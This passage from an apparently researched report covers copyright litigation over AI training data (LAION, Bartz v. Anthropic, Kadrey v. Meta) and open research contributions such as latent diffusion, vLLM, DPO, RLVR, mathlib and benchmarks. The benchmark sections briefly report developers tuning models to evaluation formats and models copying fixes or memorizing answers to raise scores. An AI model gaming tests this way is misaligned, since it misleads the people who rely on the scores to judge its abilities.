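The court accepted that comparing a picture with its caption counts as text and data mining, since the comparison yields information about a correlation. It did not decide whether training a model also counts, because Kneschke had sued over the making of the dataset.

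The judgment then depended on whether LAION was doing research. Kneschke argued that LAION's statutes mentioned only promoting research, that commercial services had trained on the dataset, and that LAION worked closely with AI companies. The court replied that scientific research includes preparatory steps, such as building a dataset that others can later learn from. It held that publishing the dataset free of charge was a non-commercial purpose, regardless of how third parties used it. It also found that Kneschke had not shown that any company had both the influence and the preferential access that would disqualify LAION. The Decoder's *German court allows non-profit LAION to scrape copyrighted images for AI training* notes that the judges looked more at what LAION did than at how it was organized.

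This settled the case, so the court did not have to decide whether section 44b also protected LAION. The judges doubted that it did, because the agency's terms of use forbade access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". LAION objected that the agency had posted this clause by January 2021, before section 44b was in force, and could not have meant it as an opt-out under that section. The judges were inclined to treat the clause as valid even though it was in ordinary English, because they thought modern software could interpret such a sentence.

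The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and went further in LAION's favour. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, the judges held that both exceptions applied. They reasoned that an opt-out must be machine-readable when the copying takes place, and that Kneschke had not shown that a machine could have read a natural-language ban in 2021. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the clause also appeared in the website's source code. That did not help him, because it was still an ordinary sentence that crawlers of the period would not have recognized as an opt-out.

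The appeal judges considered the dataset applied research because it came from a methodical and verifiable process aimed at future knowledge. They thought LAION's open-source approach inherently allowed commercial developers, like everyone else, to use the results.

Under the appeal ruling, a nonprofit keeps its protection even when companies profit from its work, as Baio feared. But on the court's reading of section 44b, a company could have made the same copy of the photograph in 2021 with no nonprofit involved. LAION's research status mattered only if the opt-out was valid, and the two Hamburg courts leaned toward different answers on that question.

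### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

The Hamburg judges allowed a further appeal because no supreme court had yet ruled on copyright and AI training, as Heise's *AI Training* reports. The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an Agence France-Presse report, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said that only the making of the dataset was at issue. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

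Koch also said that the court must refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the German judges as poised to refer questions about mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research exemptions. The judges are due to announce their decision on 17 December 2026, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026). A referral would leave the case open until the Court of Justice had answered.

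LAION has meanwhile kept collecting on a larger scale. It reports downloading 80 million videos for the video dataset it released in 2026, and it offers them for research. A ruling against LAION over a single photograph would put that kind of collecting in doubt too.

In a related case already before the Luxembourg court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar, who advises the court as an advocate general, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he still gave a provisional view. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thinks Article 4 usually permits training on protected works, but developers may not take them from plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. The judges often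 follow such opinions but don't have to.

A Munich court had taken a narrower view a year earlier, when GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the court held that section 44b covers the copying needed to build a training dataset, but not the copying that happens when a model memorizes the lyrics (LG München I, 2025). On that view, a company would be liable for what its model had memorized even if a nonprofit had assembled every file lawfully, so the company would gain very little from data laundering. If the Luxembourg court follows Szpunar, companies will have less need for laundering anyway, except to get around opt-outs.

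### Fair use and the pirated books

American law has no separate exception for research organizations. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, a nonprofit purpose counts in the user's favour, and so does a "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose. Baio worried that a court might judge the copying by the nonprofit's purpose without considering the company's.

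So far, the main rulings on books have dealt directly with the AI company. Two federal judges in San Francisco decided such cases on 23 and 25 June 2025, according to *Update Klagen* (Welp, 2025). Both cases involved Books3, the collection of pirated books that EleutherAI included in the Pile.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over copies Anthropic made for its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and later took more than 7 million copies from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. It also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup treated these as separate uses. He found that training the models was highly transformative and fair use, and that scanning purchased books was also fair use. He found that keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not fair use, even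 though Anthropic used some of them for training.

Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated copies and settled in September 2025. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two libraries. The settlement did not cover Books3. Alsup had declined to let authors sue as a group over it because the file's poor records made it hard to work out which books it contained. Authors whose books passed through a nonprofit's dataset got nothing from the settlement unless those books were also in one of the pirate libraries. That supports part of Baio's complaint, although the problem came from poor record-keeping rather than a research exemption.

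In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, objected that Meta had trained its Llama models on Books3 and on copies from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence that the models harmed the market for their books. He thought training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing texts. He also judged the downloading together with the training it served, whereas Alsup had considered the pirated library separately. A claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them remained open.

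The two judges disagreed about piracy and market harm. Neither asked whether a nonprofit had assembled Books3 for research, and both companies faced scrutiny even though someone else had collected the books. EleutherAI had documented where the books came from, which if anything weakened the legal position of those who used the dataset. Alsup noted that the Anthropic co-founder who downloaded Books3 knew the copies were unauthorized.

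Creators can also sue the nonprofit. In October 2023 a group of authors that included the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee sued EleutherAI alongside Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg. They later dropped EleutherAI from the suit and continued against the companies, which have far more money to pay damages.

In 2026 a Munich court applied the American fair use doctrine itself when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges spent 30 pages on the doctrine. They found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, and that its training in the United States infringed copyright. American judges need not follow the Munich court. But its ruling, Alsup's ruling and Szpunar's opinion all give weight to how the developer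 got the material, and passing a pirated copy through a nonprofit does not make it lawful.

### Whether open projects deserve special treatment

David Atkinson, a lawyer who has worked for Ai2, argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) that open developers should meet the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else. In his view, copying a book is the same act whether the developer sells its model or gives it away. Free release can do more harm, because others can copy the work again and nobody can recall the release. Atkinson also doubts that open models "democratize" AI, since large companies can use them too and remain dominant. He would still protect genuine non-commercial research, through a narrow safe harbour with strict conditions.

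Open groups answer that applying the same rules to everyone puts more of the burden on those who disclose their data. Authors could find their books in the Pile because EleutherAI disclosed its contents, whereas a company that keeps its sources secret is harder to sue. When EleutherAI released the Common Pile in 2025, it argued that lawsuits had done little to change where companies got their data but had made them much less willing to describe it. Recent disclosure scores fit that account. Open groups also say that outsiders cannot study how training data affects a model unless someone publishes both the data and the model.

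These are good reasons to protect disclosure and research, but they don't show that a nonprofit should be free to redistribute whole books, which neither German exception allows. Atkinson's safe harbour is fairly close to section 60d, and the main disagreement is over publication. The Hamburg appeal judges thought that giving results to everyone was part of open research, but the dataset in their case consisted of links.

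### The Common Pile

The argument over exemptions would matter less if developers could train good models on text that anyone may reuse. The Common Pile is the most direct test of whether they can. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team from EleutherAI, the University of Toronto and several other institutions, describes the dataset as 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents, old books and transcripts of openly licensed YouTube videos.

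The team accepted works in the public domain and works whose licences let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use. It also left out several large collections because of the risk of what it called licence laundering, in which someone posts another person's work under an open licence without the right to do so. A label on a file is weak evidence of permission, so even this corpus probably contains some mistakes.

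To test how useful the text was, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma and compared them with Meta's models of the same size and similar training length. The table below gives scores as rounded percentages on MMLU, a set of exam questions; HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene; and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

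| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 42 | 63 | 37 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 35 | 76 | 20 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 50 | 64 | 44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 46 | 76 | 26 |

The Comma models are better at knowledge and programming but clearly worse at everyday situations. The mix of sources probably explains this, since scholars, programmers and governments often publish under open terms, while people who write about their hobbies or daily lives seldom attach a licence. In smaller experiments, models trained on the Common Pile did better overall than models trained on the original Pile, but worse than those trained on FineWeb's ordinary web pages.

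So a developer could have matched Meta's small models of 2023 without any exemption. Whether openly licensed text could support a frontier model is much less certain. The longer Comma run had to repeat its data, some of it many times, to reach 2 trillion tokens, while OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size as the two Comma models but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored far above both.

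The case for a research exemption also rests on the need to study existing models, not only to build competitive ones. A researcher who wants to know what a commercial model learned from news sites has to copy those sites' pages, whatever their licence, and the Common Pile cannot replace them. It does weaken the claim that nonprofits must publish protected books to do useful work on language models. EleutherAI, which once made that claim for Books3, helped build the Common Pile.

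## Open models, software and training methods

University groups and nonprofits have also published model designs, software for running models and methods for training them, so a company that trained only on licensed data could still owe much of its product to open research. Companies tend to be more open about using these than about their data, probably because crediting an algorithm carries little legal risk.

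### From latent diffusion to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, the image generator in Baio's data laundering argument, is a diffusion model. To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to pictures and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the best of them took 150 to 1,000 days of processing on an Nvidia V100 chip.

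Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, argued that much of this effort went into details nobody can see. They worked in CompVis, Björn Ommer's research group, which had moved from Heidelberg to LMU Munich. Their method does the expensive work on a compressed version of the picture:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four values each, which is 48 times fewer numbers.
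2. The developer adds noise to the latent, and the network learns to predict that noise with help from the picture's caption.
3. To make a new picture, the network starts from a random grid and removes noise step by step. A decoder then turns the result into pixels in one pass.

Training minimizes the average squared error of the network's guess:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the latent after t steps of added noise, τ(y) is the caption converted into numbers, and ε_θ is the network's prediction.

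In a test of filling in missing parts of a picture, the group's latent versions were at least 2.7 times as fast as pixel versions with the same number of parameters, and made better pictures. The group also trained a 1.45-billion-parameter text-to-image model on LAION-400M. It scored 12.63 on a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones (lower is better). OpenAI's GLIDE, with about four times as many parameters, scored 12.24. A German federal ministry and the German Research Foundation funded the work.

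Stability AI supplied the computing power for the larger model that followed in 2022. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* names Rombach and Patrick Esser, who had joined the company Runway, as the project's leaders, and mentions a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The training run used only part of that cluster. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 256 chips and 150,000 hours of chip time, or about 24 days if all of them ran at once. The model also depended on frontier labs' work. Its text encoder was OpenAI's CLIP, and the idea of using a ready-made encoder came from Google's Imagen paper.

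Stability AI released the weights for free in August 2022 and built a paid image service, DreamStudio, on the model. Stability AI (2022) reported that by October the service had well over a million registered users and the company had raised $101 million from investors. Fortune (2023) put the company's valuation in that round at about $1 billion.

The two sides later disagreed about credit. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports that Ommer told Forbes Stability AI had not known about the method when his group created it, and "jumped on this wagon only later on". Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, replied that it had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator alongside LMU Munich and Runway. The paper on the method came out in December 2021, which supports Ommer's account. But in LMU Munich's announcement, *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer credits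 the extra computing power and training examples with making the model one of the most powerful of its kind.

The researchers had little say over how companies used the model. Their model card says that the weights are for research only and that the LAION training data makes the model unfit for products without further safety measures, but DreamStudio was a commercial product.

Some of the inventors now sell image models themselves. Rombach runs Black Forest Labs. He described it to G7 leaders as a 90-person frontier lab, according to the company's *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). A funding round in December 2025 valued the company at $3.25 billion. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that it counts Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among those building on its models.

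### vLLM and the memory bottleneck

Once a model is trained, much of the cost lies in running it for users. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones through a calculation called attention. The model computes a query vector q for the current token and compares it with a key vector k for each token so far. It then takes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors v:

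output = Σ a_j v_j, where a_j = exp(q · k_j ÷ √d) ÷ Σ exp(q · k_t ÷ √d)

The second sum runs over all tokens t up to the current one, and d is the length of the vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the KV cache.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculate its size for OPT, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. Each token needs two vectors of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number:

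2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes ≈ 800 KB

A conversation of 2,048 tokens, the most OPT can handle, needs about 1.6 GB of cache memory. On an A100 chip with 40 GB of memory, the model's weights take up about 65% and leave roughly 12 GB for caches. Earlier software reserved the full 1.6 GB as soon as a request arrived, in case the conversation ran to the limit, so only seven requests would fit at once, even if most of them ended after a few sentences. In the systems that Kwon and colleagues tested, only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held actual tokens.

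PagedAttention borrows from the way operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks, assigns a new block only when a conversation needs one, and keeps a table of where each block is. A request that uses 500 tokens takes up 0.4 GB, so about 30 such requests fit in 12 GB. Several answers to one prompt can also share the blocks that hold the prompt. A chip spends much of its time loading the model's weights, but it can load them once for a whole batch, so larger batches produce more text for the same money.

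Kwon and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, built this method into a free program called vLLM. In their tests, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as Nvidia's FasterTransformer and another system, Orca, with no extra delay for users.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek has said it built its inference engine, the software that runs its models, on vLLM. It had changed an early copy so much to suit its own models and computers that it decided not to publish the whole engine, which it lacked the staff to maintain. It offered to contribute parts of it instead. Engineers at the software company Red Hat also work on vLLM. Goin, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *How we optimized vLLM for DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they adapted the program to DeepSeek's reasoning model and planned to add code that DeepSeek had released. Improvements thus flow both ways between the university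 project and companies.

Companies have also adopted PagedAttention without using vLLM. Nvidia added it to its own serving software, TensorRT-LLM. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reports that this could increase delays by up to 5%, and that vLLM's attention code was up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, a program that grew out of work at Stanford. That slowdown applies only to the attention step, so it doesn't cancel out vLLM's gain in total output. FlashAttention processes attention in pieces small enough for the chip's fastest memory, so it doesn't write the full table of token-to-token scores to slower memory.

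Prabhu and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft Research India, objected that paging forces programmers to rewrite attention code. Eight months after the vLLM paper, they published a way to manage the memory without rewriting that code. A company that wants to stop relying on vLLM therefore has other options, though it would have to maintain them or find someone who does.

### Direct preference optimization

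In post-training, developers often have pairs of answers to the same question and know which one people preferred. The standard way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came largely from OpenAI and DeepMind. The developer first trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

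In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and other researchers at Stanford showed that the reward model was unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimizing

L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y_w) ÷ π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) ÷ π_ref(y_l)) ] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π(y) is the probability the model assigns to an answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before this stage began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

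At the start, the model and its copy give the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

DPO takes less compute than RLHF because it needs no reward model and generates no new answers during training. Meta openly used it to post-train Llama 3 in 2024. The labs had already worked out the goal of RLHF, which is to satisfy people's preferences without straying far from the original model, and Stanford developed DPO as a simpler way to reach it.

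### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

People's preferences are a poor guide to whether a long calculation is right. Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe therefore follows DPO with another stage, for tasks that a program can check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward for answer y to prompt x is

v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

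Training maximizes the average of

v(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version that entered this stage. The training loop works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer to one of about 30,000 prompts. These are school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a word limit.
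2. A program compares the final answer with the known solution, or tests the constraint, and assigns the reward. An answer that hits the length limit before it is finished incurs a penalty of 10.
3. A second network estimates how much reward to expect. If the answer did better than expected, the training algorithm makes it more likely, and if it did worse, less likely.
4. The updated model writes the next batch of answers.

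For mathematics problems, the program checks only the final result, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number earns the full reward. Generating responses is often the slowest part of the training loop, and Ai2 ran it on separate chips using vLLM.

The table shows how Ai2's largest model (405 billion parameters) scored after each stage. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH contains competition problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions. In AlpacaEval 2, another model judges which reply is better. The safety score is the average of six tests.

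| Test | After supervised examples | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of ten tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO made the replies much more appealing but made the model worse at competition mathematics. RLVR more than made up for that loss. It helped Ai2's other models less, raising the average score by 0.4 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.1 in the 70-billion one, and both scored slightly lower on safety. Ai2 also found that average scores usually fell if the model drifted too far from its starting point. The largest run took 46 hours on 256 chips, or about 12,000 chip-hours.

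Ai2's name for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has caught on, but the idea is older. Ai2 describes RLVR in its paper as a simplified form of earlier methods for teaching models to reason, and cites earlier work that did the same for mathematics alone. Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it with PPO, an algorithm OpenAI published in 2017.

Two months before Tülu 3, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, but it kept the details secret. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, using an algorithm it had published about a year earlier. There is no public evidence that either lab took the method from Ai2. Ai2's contribution was to test the method as part of a general post-training recipe and publish the data and code so anyone could run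 it.

### Lean and mathlib

Checking a proof requires checking the argument, not just the final answer. Lean, a programming language that began at Microsoft Research, lets a computer check every step. Volunteers, many of them professional mathematicians, have written mathlib, a Lean library of definitions and more than 200,000 theorems.

An AI system that writes Lean proofs starts from a statement and proposes a step. Lean returns either an error or a list of what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, Lean checks the whole proof and the system gets its reward. The mathlib library supplies most of the definitions and theorems that these proofs build on. Without it, a system asked about prime numbers would first have to define them and prove the basic facts about them. The library's proofs also serve as training examples.

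Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof first on human proofs in mathlib, then by reinforcement learning on tens of millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Two other systems that built on mathlib, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, each produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad that year. In January 2026 Aristotle wrote a Lean proof, based on an argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that settled a question Paul Erdős had posed about factorials.

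Labs can also do advanced mathematics without mathlib. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with models that wrote proofs in ordinary language, which human graders then checked. mathlib is most useful when a lab wants to compute rewards millions of times without human graders. A lab can copy the library freely, but the copy will go out of date as volunteers add to the original, unless the lab keeps taking their updates or extends the copy on its own.

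### Fully open models in late 2026

Besides Pythia, BLOOM and Olmo, Lambert counts Hugging Face's SmolLM and a newer project, Marin, as fully open. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, develops another, K2 Horizon. Most open models are released only once finished, but Marin's work is public from the first day. According to Linåker and colleagues, its contributors propose changes on the code-sharing site GitHub and review one another's work, as open-source programmers do.

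Fully open projects such as Olmo and Marin are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Mozilla puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, but that estimate is for open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, not fully open ones.

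Ai2 announced four fully open releases for the week of 30 November 2026. The first, Olmicro, is a set of five small language models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, that share a design and training recipe. Ai2 published copies of the models saved throughout training, with the code and logs, so that researchers can see when an ability appears or restart training from an earlier point with a different recipe. Pythia, from 2023, was made for the same kind of research, but language models have changed a great deal since then.

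The second release is a research agent, a model that answers questions by searching and reading many documents. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* explains that training such an agent can take about 10 million searches, which developers usually buy from a commercial search service. Ai2 instead collected the web pages in advance and built a local system to search them. In its experiments, this cut the search bill from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average search wait per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. The 4-billion-parameter agent beat the strongest earlier open agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, by an average of 9.7 points across ten benchmarks, and did equally well on the live web.

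A frontier lab has little use for either model because its own models are far more capable, and it can save as many intermediate copies of them as it likes. Ai2's training technique may be more useful. The $4,500 would be negligible to OpenAI, but the shorter wait would let its chips do more training in the same time. OpenAI could take the method from Ai2's published code, or it may already have something similar.

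Outside researchers depend on these models far more than the labs do. Ai2 says its open releases have helped independent teams find unintended behaviour in models and trace where reasoning abilities come from. But the supply of fully open models is fragile, because Ai2 has lost staff and Nvidia has bought Hugging Face. If Olmo ended, the labs would have fewer published experiments to draw on, and many academics would lose the model they study.

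## Benchmarks built by universities and nonprofits

Training methods such as RLVR need a program that checks whether an answer is right, and a benchmark comes with one. But a benchmark can influence a model even if nobody trains on it. Researchers publish a set of tasks, and labs begin to report their scores when they launch models. Teams at the labs then try different data and training methods and keep whatever raises the score. Eventually most models get nearly everything right, or the answers leak into the training data, and somebody has to write a harder test.

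Labs have commercial reasons to care about benchmark results. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) describes evaluations as advertisements as well as scorecards, because developers use them to attract customers and justify huge investments.

### The Evaluation Harness

Many benchmarks are little more than a file of questions, so users need software to put the questions to a model and mark the answers. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness does this for a large number of benchmarks. Its download page, *lm-eval*, lists Nvidia, Cohere and Mosaic ML among dozens of organizations that use the harness internally. Hugging Face also used it to build the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

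Marking is difficult because a model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem, but there are several ways to read off which option a model prefers. Take a question from MMLU about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the Harness can work out how likely the model is to continue the question with each answer. The basic score, which the Harness reports as "acc", adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

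score = Σ log P(token, given everything before it)

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so extra tokens lower the total and long answers tend to lose. As EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains, the Harness therefore reports a second score, "acc_norm", which divides the total by the answer's length in bytes (about one per letter in English). The answers in this table come from MMLU, but the log-probabilities are invented.

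| Answer | Bytes | Total | Total per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| via protein transporters called GLUT4 (correct) | 37 | −12.0 | −0.32 |
| only in the presence of insulin | 31 | −11.2 | −0.36 |
| via hexokinase | 14 | −7.5 | −0.54 |
| via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 36 | −16.0 | −0.44 |

The model's answer counts as wrong under "acc" because hexokinase has the highest total score, but as right under "acc_norm" because the correct answer has the highest score per byte.

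Other programs show the model four lettered options and score only the letter it chooses. The Berkeley team's original MMLU code compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and ignores all other tokens. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, scores whatever the model would write next. If the correct answer is A and the model gives A a probability of 20%, the other letters less, and the word "The" 30%, the Berkeley code marks it correct and HELM marks it wrong.

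These choices can change how models rank on a leaderboard. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared the three programs after users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far below their published MMLU results. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with HELM, 63.6% with the original code and 48.8% with the Harness as it stood in January 2023. Falcon 40B scored 52.7% with the Harness, higher than LLaMA 65B, but scored lower than LLaMA 65B with the other two programs. Volunteers then changed the Harness to match the original code.

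*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that correcting for answer length often goes too far and favours long answers. It proposed a rule that accounts for how long answers usually are.

EleutherAI also developed models, so it had an interest in how benchmarks were scored. Its GPT-NeoX-20B correctly answered 72% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a school science test, when scored on the full answers. When it had to choose a letter, it got only 27% right, about the same as guessing. Biderman and colleagues point out that if the lettered format had been standard at the time, researchers could easily have concluded that the Pile, which the model was trained on, was poor training data.

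The Harness gives EleutherAI some influence over how people test open models, but much less over the labs. When model developers agree on a procedure for a benchmark, EleutherAI uses it in the Harness, even over the benchmark's official code. Biderman and colleagues say this is partly because people who train models are harder to influence than people who mainly evaluate them. Many developers of closed models also withhold token probabilities, so outsiders cannot run the standard version of some tests and have to rely on the developer's figures. Smaller developers did respond to the Harness, but some did so by tuning their models to the exact separators it used on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which raised their scores without making the models more capable.

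### SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built it at Princeton from GitHub, where software projects keep public records of reported problems ("issues") and proposed code changes ("pull requests"). They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and filtered them in two steps:

1. They kept changes that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that also altered the project's tests.
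2. They ran the tests before and after each change, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

This left 2,294 tasks. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. It solves the task if its fix passes the same tests that the human fix passed, including tests that check that nothing else broke. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

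The same method can produce training data. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 further pairs of issues and fixes from 37 other projects and used them to train two models. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended the method to seven more programming languages and provided 1,632 test tasks and 4,723 tasks for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. One required the model to reproduce a warning message word for word, although the issue never mentioned a warning. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one. A serious objection from any of the three excluded a task, and 68.3% failed the review. OpenAI chose 500 tasks from the rest and published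 them with Jimenez and Yang as co-authors. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the increase did not come only from choosing easier tasks.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model launches, but the labs did not all run the same set of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because some tasks would not run reliably on their systems. The SWE-bench team ran the current models itself in February 2026, and Willison (2026) welcomed having results that the labs had not reported themselves (*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

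Four days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers had checked 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the issue never specified.

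Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that worked only from the descriptions should not have scored much above 84%. The best score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%. By September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a model-testing company, showed Claude Opus 5 at 97%. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks unchanged, the model failed only 15 and must have solved at least 67 of the flawed ones. Newer models may be better at guessing what a project's maintainers wanted, but some have probably memorized the answers.

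Passing the tests does not guarantee good code either. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed and would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying fixes from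 the projects' histories.

OpenAI blames much of this on the source material. Programmers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, so the tests often don't match the issues closely enough to evaluate a model. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks for testing models. That would cost far more than collecting old pull requests, and many university groups may not be able to afford it.

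### Contamination and canary strings

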